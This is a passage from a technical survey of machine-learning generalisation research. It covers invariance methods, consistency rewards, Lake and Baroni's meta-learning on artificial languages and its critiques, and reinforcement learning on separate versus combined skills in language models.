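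On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose the settings using data from the test environment, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. Validation data from the original training environments would favour the shortcut, because there colour is right 85% of the time and the digit only 75%. IRM can work on this task, but finding a good λ may require data from the test environment, which the researcher is not supposed to have. These scores are averages over three held-out environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) points out that methods can do well in two of them and still fail badly in the one with reversed colours.

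In DomainBed, "ordinary training" included augmentation on all datasets except the digits. The networks trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, some of them in greyscale. The specialised methods added little to this. Since augmentation itself trains for invariance, the result does not show that such training is useless.

Newer results for IRM are no better. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 85.5% for Fishr, a later method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 62.2% for both IRM and ordinary training when the pretrained part of the network is frozen. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran an information-bottleneck method from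 Ahuja and colleagues and found it 1.5 points worse than ordinary training on one dataset and 1.3 points better on another.

One possible reason is that penalizing variation makes the network fit the training data less well, which can also make it perform worse on other data, as *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to combinations of video, sound, text and vibration. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That conclusion fits the results for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but not those for diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. The gains were also hard to transfer between tasks. The best method for recognising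 kitchen activities from video and sound did slightly worse than ordinary training on motor faults.

Pretraining now matters more than these penalties. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started every method from the same model, pretrained on captioned images. Average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets was 65.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 65.0% with CORAL, but 71.5% for the pretrained model without fine-tuning. The best single method, CLIPood, reached 78.1% by staying close to the pretrained model. On images that the pretrained model had matched poorly to their labels, CLIPood scored 57.1%, compared with 75.8% for a model trained on data from the test environment.

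### Consistency rewards for language models

Templates like those behind GSM-Symbolic can generate any number of training variants for language models. If the test variants come from the same templates, higher accuracy shows only that training covered those templates. A better test uses a kind of change that was absent from training.

When the right answer is unknown, developers can reward consistency through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a common version. The model answers problem x N times, and p̂(y|x) is the share of attempts that end in answer y. The reward is the negative entropy,

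Σ_y p̂(y|x) ln p̂(y|x).

If six of eight attempts at Mia's problem give 19 and two give 29, the reward is −0.56. If all eight agree, the reward is 0, its maximum, even if they all give 29. The reward therefore helps only if the model's most common answer is usually right.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for giving similar answers to six paraphrases of a question. For long, open-ended answers, it drops the reward for accuracy, so a model could earn a high reward by giving the same vague answer to every paraphrase.

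*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses a safer design that ties the reward for consistency to correctness. It shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question and checks whether the same written reasoning still leads to the same option. This raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics with images, compared with reinforcement learning on answers alone. The models also became more consistent when the options were shuffled, but that is weaker evidence because training had also shuffled them.

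### Abstracting a problem before solving it

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trained models to remove the details that vary, instead of training them on more variants. For Mia's problem, the method works as follows.

1. A language model replaces the numbers with symbols: Mia has in0 boxes of in1 pencils and gives away in2.
2. The trained model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in symbols: out0 = in0 × in1, then out1 = out0 − in2.
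3. A script extracts these equations.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and gets 19.

The training data consist of GSM8K training problems with solutions rewritten in this form. After fine-tuning on them, the model goes through reinforcement learning with two rewards. One is for a correct final answer. The other measures how close the model's equations A′ are to the expected equations A:

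r = r_max × (1 − EditDistance(A′, A) / max(length of A′, length of A)).

If the model writes "out0 = in0 + in1" instead of "out0 = in0 × in1", one of five symbols is wrong, so it gets 80% of the maximum for that equation.

The table compares AbstRaL with reinforcement learning that uses ordinary written solutions to the same problems. It covers two Qwen2.5 models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion that is specialised in mathematics. The training data contained none of the altered versions.

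| Test | Small, ordinary (%) | Small, AbstRaL (%) | Large, ordinary (%) | Large, AbstRaL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K | 38.0 | 46.7 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| Changed numbers | 30.9 | 46.7 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| Rephrased | 40.8 | 46.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Irrelevant condition added | 15.2 | 36.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |

The small model improved on every test. For the large model, AbstRaL reduced the drop caused by changed numbers from 7.4 points to 0.1, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the original problems. Gao and colleagues suggest that this score may have fallen because the method undoes overfitting to familiar problems. The large model's gain of 0.8 points on problems with an irrelevant condition could be due to chance.

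Stability under changed numbers also comes partly from the design, because the trained model works with symbols in place of the numbers. The irrelevant conditions are a better test of what it learned. The small model's gain there does not depend on outside tools, since it still scored 35.6% when it did every step itself. Without the format that lists smaller questions and quotes the relevant conditions, it scored 23.6%.

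### Too much invariance

Changing one word in Mia's problem, so that she finds 5 pencils instead of losing 5, changes the answer from 19 to 29. A program that generates paraphrases by swapping similar words might treat the two versions as equivalent. Augmentation would then train the model to answer 19 to both, and a consistency loss would penalise it for giving different answers.

The damage can occur even when both versions have correct labels. Suppose the model gives the right answer probability p on each version and the other version's answer probability 1 − p. If the penalty is the squared difference between the probabilities that it gives to 19, the average loss per version is

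−ln p + λ(2p − 1)².

Without the penalty, the best value of p is 1. With λ = 1 it is about 0.68, and with λ = 10 about 0.52, so the model is nearly guessing between the two answers. More training would not help, because these values minimise the loss.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal", which helps only if the removed feature does not matter. IRM may also discard a useful feature if that feature's reliability varies between environments. According to *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), earlier work argues that aggressive training for invariance often discards features that a network needs to tell classes apart. Knowing the environment can even help classifiers: in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), those given information about a picture's style usually did better on PACS than those trained on the pooled data without it.

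A test that contains only harmless changes cannot detect excess invariance, since a model that ignores the changed word gets full marks. None of the changes in the AbstRaL table requires a different operation. AbstRaL's rewards penalise writing a plus sign in place of a minus, which should offer some protection. But a direct test would pair each paraphrase with a near-copy that has a different answer, and count a success only when the model gets both right.

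## Meta-learning on many small artificial languages

Consistency training teaches a network which changes to ignore, but not how to combine parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer directly for that skill on 100,000 artificial languages. They reported that it combined words as systematically as people do, and that this result met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain systematicity. Two later critiques dispute both claims.

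### One language per episode

The method is called meta-learning for compositionality. Each round of training, or episode, works as follows.

1. A program draws a random grammar for a language of seven words. Four words each name a colour. The other three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of neighbouring words.
2. The program generates 14 study examples, each a phrase with its sequence of colours, and 10 phrases as queries.
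3. The transformer receives a query and all the study examples as one input. It never receives the grammar.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the right sequence of colours more probable. The transformer also practises copying the answers to the study examples.
5. The next episode uses a new grammar, in which the words have new meanings.

Meta-learning raises p(y|x, S), the probability of the right answer y given a query x and a set of study examples S, whereas ordinary training raises p(y|x). Memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help, because the word may mean something else in the next episode. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the transformer has to work out a new language from its input, as with in-context learning.

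The table shows eight of the 14 study examples from one version of the language that Lake and Baroni kept for testing.

| Phrase | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The last example shows that "zup" applies before "kiki". In the query "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", the part before "kiki" gives green red green and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. "Gazzer" appears only by itself in the study examples, and the answer is longer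 than any in those examples.

### The comparison with people

Twenty-five people learned the test language online from the same 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. Ten transformers trained on other languages averaged 92.9%, and the best scored 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. A transformer trained only on the 14 examples scored zero in all ten runs, so the others' success depended on their practice in other languages.

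When Lake and Baroni instead sampled the best transformer's answers in proportion to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. The match is partly a result of training, which paired a fifth of queries with answers from an error-prone procedure, a share chosen to reflect human accuracy. The procedure imitated two habits they had seen in people, giving every word exactly one colour and mixing up the two sides of a function. The first habit accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the transformer's.

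A symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same error patterns predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer, with a log-likelihood of −357.2 compared with −358.1 (closer to zero is better). The transformer was much better than the symbolic model at predicting people's guesses about phrases without any study examples, after it was trained on other participants' guesses about the same phrases.

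The transformer behaved less like people on a task it had not been trained on. In Lake and Baroni's supplementary experiment, people gave a new word a new meaning in 68.2% of trials, and did so less often after seeing counterexamples. A version of the transformer trained on both earlier tasks did so in 98.0% of trials, regardless of the counterexamples.

### Shuffled meanings in SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS each contain only one language, so Lake and Baroni created others by shuffling word meanings in the training data. "Jump" might mean LOOK in one SCAN episode and WALK in another, while words such as "twice" kept their meanings. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

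| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Meta-learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, held-out "jump" | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| SCAN, held-out "around right" | 48.9 | 100.0 |
| SCAN, held-out "opposite right" | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9 | 99.1 |

Shuffling gives the network a large hint by showing which words are interchangeable. The permutation-equivariant network that solved SCAN earlier had the same symmetry built into its design. Shuffling also weakens the "jump" test. The procedure shuffles words and actions independently, so in roughly one episode in 12 "jump" takes another verb's place in the data and still means JUMP. The network can then train on "jump twice" with its real meaning, which is the kind of combination the split withholds.

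Shuffling words does not create new sentence structures, and meta-learning scored zero on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if its queries differ from its study examples. They do not expect it to work on episodes of an unfamiliar kind.

### New phrases in the test language

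Goodale and Mascarenhas tested how far the skill extends within the test language. They used the released transformer with the highest accuracy, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples the same, generated 100 new query strings and ran each one under every assignment of words to colours. The transformer solved 51 strings under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

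The 24 strings with mixed results are the clearest failures, because changing which word means which colour should not affect whether the transformer can solve a string. The 25 it never solved are harder to interpret. The language has no brackets, so a solver that consistently grouped the words differently would also score zero on some strings.

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one string. In the words of the table above, it could be "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", with the answer green green green red green red. Accuracy depended on the colour of the word that had appeared only by itself, here "gazzer", and was 16% for yellow but 62% for green. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, which raised average accuracy from 46% to 64% and narrowed the range to 41–76%. The order of the examples should not matter, so this improvement is evidence of another failure of invariance. Some of the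 wrong answers fit a different grouping of the words, and accepting them would raise the averages to 70% and 86%.

They compare this string with "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the transformer had solved, and call the difference very minor. But the solved string is much easier, because its answer is six greens under either grouping and a transformer that put the parts in the wrong order would still be right. The effect of the held-out colour is stronger evidence because the string stays the same. However, it comes from a single trained network. Testing several would show whether yellow is always the hardest colour.

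### Numbers outside the trained range

In training, every function produced between 2 and 8 colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the number in the rule "repeat three times" and found that the transformer could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or once. It also failed to copy answers from the study examples when the rule was outside the trained range. Transformers often have difficulty producing answers longer than those in training, which could explain the failure at nine repetitions but not at one.

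Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new transformers on different mixtures of rules. One that had trained on shorter and longer rules, but none of length 4, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. The researchers expect that people would have no such trouble, but they did not test anyone.

Lake and Baroni had reported more than 99% accuracy on 26 rules that were absent from training, but all of those rules produced eight colours, which was within the trained range. The two results are compatible because the transformer could learn a new arrangement of colours but not a rule of an untrained length.

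### Familiar grammars and a confused rule

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, by Tim Woydt and colleagues, questions how new the validation languages were. Apart from the names of the words and colours, 179 of the 200 languages reuse a set of three functions from training. The transformers' average accuracy of 95.3% on these languages therefore mostly measures performance on familiar sets of functions.

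Woydt and colleagues also collected ten answers to every query from the transformer trained to imitate human errors. On the three worst of 200 languages, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. Some errors are expected because it was trained to make them.

In one language, the transformer often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice", a mistake more informative than the scores. The only study example with that word also used the word for "thrice", applying both to a single colour to give six circles. The transformer's reading would have given nine, so a solver that checked its guess against the example would have noticed the error. Woydt and colleagues argue that a system needs to propose, test and revise rules, which a network that answers immediately has little opportunity to do.

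Models that write a chain of thought can work this way, but neither critique tested one. In 2023, Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4, which scored 58% when the examples were sorted from short to long and 14% when they were in random order.

### The case for incentives and practice

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply to either critique. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) comes closest to a defence. It argues that ordinary training gives a network no reward for combining familiar parts in new ways, so researchers have underestimated what networks can learn. Meta-learning makes the desired skill part of the training objective. It can also reduce forgetting when each episode teaches a network one image task and then another, and scores it on both.

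Goodale and Mascarenhas object that a network with fixed weights cannot learn new words or adapt to a different task. They contrast it with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights and then adjusts them on each new task. Irie and Lake prefer their own approach because it trains the whole learning procedure and often performs better. But they acknowledge that a network trained on one kind of problem will probably not handle very different ones. This fits the failures outside the trained range, and it limits the claim to skills that someone has thought to include in training.

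They suggest that ordinary text gives language models broader practice of the same sort, for example when a passage introduces a new term and then uses it in a new combination. This practice might explain some of these models' success.

### Behaviour and explanation

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a perfect score would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to explain why all human minds are systematic. A reader can reject this argument and still accept that the errors count against Lake and Baroni's behavioural claim.

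Practice could in principle explain why every child becomes systematic, if every child's surroundings reward using new words in new combinations. But for now this is only a hypothesis. Lake and Baroni say that their training procedure is not a plausible account of development, and Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on experience like a child's.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues propose that symbolic systems describe the problems minds have to solve, and neural networks describe how minds solve them. The researchers still see a gap between networks and people in compositionality, though a smaller one than ever before. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also allowed that networks might implement a symbolic system, so part of the remaining dispute is about whether the symbolic or the neural description explains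 cognition.

Evidence about internal representations is more relevant to that dispute than further test scores. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) identified the components that a small transformer used to infer and combine rules. They confirmed the components' role by disabling them, and steered the transformer's behaviour by editing its internal activity.

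McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for a specific kind of structure, in which a network stores each word together with its role in the sentence. They approximated an internal state h as

h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b convert the result into the network's own format. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid whose columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "dogs chase cats" has the same columns in reverse order. Simply adding the word vectors would give (4, 3) for both.

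McCoy and colleagues replaced networks' real states with these approximations and found that behaviour changed little. The approach worked for small networks and seven language models. They could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" by changing a role in the formula. The formula also predicted the states for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though they had fitted it only to sentences with that word in other roles.

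These results are evidence against the view that ordinary networks lack structured representations. They do not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation, because they do not show that training must produce such representations.

### Combining changes to shapes on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* applies Lake and Baroni's method to puzzles about coloured shapes on a 10 × 10 grid. In each episode, each of three cues signals one change. For example, an L-shaped object moves down one cell, a green object flips horizontally, and any object that shares the grid with a grey diagonal object grows upwards. The 12 study examples show each cue alone twice and each pair of cues twice. The query has all three cues, so the model must make all three changes.

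The researchers trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 episodes. The three-way combinations of changes in the test episodes did not occur as queries in training. An easier version of the task instead gave three study examples of the same three-way combination as the query. The table gives the share of grids that were exactly right.

| Model | Same combination shown (%) | Only single cues and pairs shown (%) |
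|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| 8-billion-parameter model for grid puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, trained further on the test episodes' study examples | not tested | 78.2 |
| Small transformer with meta-learning | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The comparison with the first three models is not a fair test of reasoning ability. The small transformer had been trained on tens of thousands of episodes with the same grids, cues and changes, while the general-purpose models had only a prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini also did poorly when the examples showed the full combination, so some of their errors must come from inferring the changes or manipulating the grid. In more than 30% of its errors on the harder version, o3-mini made only one of the three changes. It may not have inferred that all three applied, although the pairs were evidence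 for this. Stating this rule in the prompt would help to show whether that caused these errors.

The 8-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison after further training on the study examples, which included no three-way combinations. This training raised its accuracy from under 1% to almost exactly that of the small transformer. Practice on this family of puzzles therefore explains the small transformer's lead better than a general advantage in combining parts does, although the small transformer reached the same accuracy with about 1/1,400 as many parameters.

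The transformer also relied heavily on the pairs. It averaged 86.7% across four ways of dividing the episodes into training and test sets. This average fell to 21.0% when the researchers removed the pairs from the study examples, but only to 75.3% when they removed the single cues. The transformer was much better at extending a combination of two changes to three than at combining three separate changes.

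## Reinforcement learning on separate and combined skills

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have to decide whether a model should practise skills separately or in combination, a choice that also arises in meta-learning. Problems that need a single skill are easier to write and check, but a model that masters them may still fail when a problem needs several. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on how often that happens.

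### Rewards for checkable answers

Imitation training raises the probability of every token in a set of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers requires only the final answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

The experiments below all use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in training is

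Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts at the problem about Mia's pencils give the right answer, 19. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

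*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on older tests of new combinations, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning came after a first round of imitation, because training on rewards alone was unstable.

| Test | Llama, imitation (%) | Llama, rewards (%) | Qwen, imitation (%) | Qwen, rewards (%) |
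|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, held-out "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, high divergence | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Rewards raised scores on every test, but mostly by only 1 to 3 points. Neither method made these models reliable on the "turn left" split, where Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network, which was much smaller, had scored 90.3%.

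### Tasks as dependency graphs

To compare practice on parts with practice on combinations, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, represent a task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first one's output. For a node v,

x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, outputs of the nodes that v depends on), z_v = f(x_v).

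Here ℓ_v is the information the problem gives for this step, ψ_v assembles the input x_v, f is the skill, and z_v is the result.

Their main example is building a binary search tree, which stores numbers so that smaller ones go to the left of any entry and larger ones to the right. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the steps are:

1. Insert 1 into the empty tree, where it becomes the top entry.
2. Insert 2. It is larger than 1, so it goes to the right of 1.
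3. Insert 3. It is larger than both 1 and 2, so it goes to the right of 2.

The graph is a chain of three insertions. In the last step, ℓ_v is the number 3, and the step needs only one earlier output, the tree containing 1 and 2. If a model had wrongly put 2 to the left of 1, a correct insertion would put 3 directly to the right of 1, and the final tree would be wrong even though the last step was right.

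He and colleagues distinguish three kinds of graph:

- **Single-skill chains** repeat one operation, such as insertion.
- **Mixed chains** switch between operations, here insertion and deletion.
- **Branching graphs** contain separate lines of work that later merge. The test task is building a segment tree, which stores a summary, such as the sum, for each stretch of a list. For the list 4, 1, 3, 6, a model could add the first half (5) and the second half (9) in either order, but it needs both results to get 14.

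### Training on single operations or whole sequences

The chain experiments used five data structures, including arrays and search trees. In a single-operation problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then have to delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

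He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on combined problems, for the same number of steps. They trained on lengths of 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Length means the size of the starting structure for single operations and the number of operations for combined problems.

Training on single operations usually improved accuracy on them but transferred poorly to combined problems, helping a little on single-skill chains and little or not at all on mixed chains. Training on combined problems improved accuracy on those problems and largely preserved or improved it on single operations. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on mixed chains.

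The difference was largest on branching graphs. Every model was nearly perfect on single operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on these quickly fell to almost zero on the combined task as problems got longer. Accumulated error alone is unlikely to explain this, because a model with 99% accuracy per operation and independent errors would still complete 74% of 30-operation problems. The model trained on combined problems did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

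The comparison favours combined training in two ways. A combined problem contains 5 to 10 operations, so the same number of training steps gives more practice. The combined tests also resemble the combined training problems except in length. However, extra practice is a weak explanation for the branching result, since the models had almost nothing left to learn about the single operations.

He and colleagues also tried imitation on mixed chains, using program-written solutions. Imitation worked well at the training lengths but much less well on longer problems, where reinforcement learning was better. Combined training also remained effective when the search trees had a different shape, but it helped only modestly on tasks that needed new skills, such as working in several dimensions.

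A pilot study on calling software tools showed the same asymmetry, but it is weaker evidence about chaining because the combined requests needed several calls in parallel, and the model did not have to feed one call's result into the next. A model trained only on single calls may simply have learned to stop after one.

### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

He and colleagues explain the poor transfer with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation problems, q(c) the share of those problems that present situation c, and μ_t(c) the chance of meeting c at step t of a combined problem when all earlier steps were right. Then

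P(failure on the combined problem) ≤ C × ε, where C is the largest value of Σ_t μ_t(c) / q(c) over all situations c.

If the single-operation problems match the situations in a ten-step chain, C is 10. Errors can compound across the steps, so an error rate of 1% on single operations guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% on the whole chain.

Chains can fail much more often when they involve unfamiliar situations. Suppose half of the ten steps follow a deletion that leaves the structure in an unusual state, and such states make up 1% of the single-operation problems. C is then 5 / 0.01 = 500, so a 1% error rate on single operations gives a bound of 500%, which guarantees nothing. A model could fail on every unusual state, still score 99% on single operations, and fail nearly every chain. Branching graphs also involve choosing which operation to do next, and single-operation training never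 includes that choice.

Transfer from combined problems to single-operation problems is easier than the reverse because the first step of a combined problem is a single-operation problem. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that rarely fails combined problems must rarely fail first steps.

The bound shows that good single-step accuracy does not guarantee success, but it does not show that a model will fail. A model that had learned a general insertion procedure would also handle unusual states. Testing single operations on states from the middle of real chains would show whether unfamiliar states cause the failures.

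### Mathematical skills that do not combine

Experiments in mathematics also found poor transfer from separate skills. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, generated problems from 40 templates and tested three kinds of generalisation:

- **Exploratory** tests use the same method on harder problems. Training might ask how many rectangles fit the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and the test might use a twelve-sided figure.
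- **Compositional** tests combine two methods that training covered separately.
- **Transformative** tests look familiar but need a different method. Training might count words by listing cases. The test asks how many words of length n one can make from n − 1 copies each of three letters. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use one letter throughout.

Each experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems. Exploratory gains varied widely. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles, but in geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on separate skills raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by 6 points or less. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems, it fell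 by 30 points from 70%, perhaps because training had strengthened a method that did not suit them.

Some of the compositional tests need more than the two trained skills. In one pair, the skills are finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A solver that found and compared the real roots of both polynomials would miss this factor. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose combinations that cannot be solved by applying the skills in sequence, so failure may reflect a missing insight as well as an inability to combine skills.

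### Bouncing balls and program modules

Training on skills separately transferred much better when the model wrote programs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with OMEGA, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of balls bouncing inside polygons. Training used 1,000 problems for each of six separate features, such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test of the balls' positions at given times.

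The trained model scored 60% to 70% on unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost zero before training. In the exploratory tests, accuracy ranged from 50% to 75% on slightly harder problems but fell to single digits on the hardest. Accuracy remained near zero on qualitatively new dynamics, such as starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path perfectly.

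Sun and colleagues suggest that programs combine by merging modules, whereas OMEGA's problems require a new strategy. State tracking also helps explain the contrast with the data-structure experiments. A simulation program stores the positions and speeds, and the computer carries them from step to step, but a model working through a chain of insertions and deletions has to track every intermediate state itself.

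### Separate skills as a prerequisite

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) recommend teaching separate skills first, which seems to be the opposite of what He and colleagues concluded. Their questions combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt names a company's new chief editor, and the model must recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner does. The people are invented, so the model could not have learned these facts in pretraining.

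They first trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B by imitation, either on the two skills separately or on combined questions. The table gives accuracy on combined questions.

| Imitation training | Familiar sequences of relations (%) | New sequences of familiar relations (%) | At least one relation absent from training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

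After imitation on combined questions, the model still scored 76.3% on new combinations (middle column). Cheng and colleagues say that this method "collapses" outside its training data, but that describes only the last column.

They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well. Models that had imitated a small share of the combined questions started at about the same accuracy as the two-skill model but barely improved. On relations absent from the training questions, accuracy was more than twice as high after reinforcement learning as after further imitation.

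The two studies are compatible if separate skills are necessary but not sufficient for solving combined problems. In both, models trained only on separate skills did poorly on combined problems, and reinforcement learning on combined problems improved results greatly. He and colleagues needed no separate first stage, probably because their starting model could already insert and delete. Cheng and colleagues had to first teach facts that no model could have learned beforehand. A model probably needs the separate skills before combined training begins, whether or not it learned them in a separate stage.

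### Practice on chained problems

Combined practice can also make better use of problems that a model already solves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model soon solved about 75% of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, so it no longer learned anything from those problems. They made harder problems by joining easy ones. In one example, X is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X = 5 + 2 = 7. Y is 6 less than X, which is 1, and it replaces the number 1 in a second problem.

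The next table compares models trained on the original problems with models trained on pairs. The test problems chain three parts, one more than any problem in training.

| Model size | Trained on single problems (%) | Trained on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

These gains do not show how much better the models became at chaining. If the parts were independent, raising accuracy on each part from 74% to 89% would be enough to explain the 4-billion-parameter model's gain. Training on the pairs also made the models familiar with the wording of the test problems. Measuring the composition gap before and after training would separate these causes.

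Controls on ordinary benchmarks give better evidence that the link between problems matters. With the same number of training problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. It averaged 24.8% after training on pairs without a link, and 28.0% when the intermediate value was supplied. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model having to work out the first answer and use it.

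### New combinations without extra length

Three-part problems are both new and longer than two-part ones, so the Composition-RL results mix the effects of composition and length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the two with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

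They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. To test composition, they kept to three or four numbers but removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number versions such as A/(B + C) + D. The model still learned to produce these patterns correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

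Accuracy also depended on how the parts of a solution were arranged. When the last operation in a four-number solution was division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time if each side had two numbers, 77% if the left side had three, and 61% if the right side had three. An expression with three numbers on the right, such as A/(B − C/D), requires planning ahead because the model has to write "A/" before the complicated part. On five-number puzzles, the model soon wrote most patterns at least once, but it reached 80% accuracy on far fewer.

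### When pretraining contained no combinations

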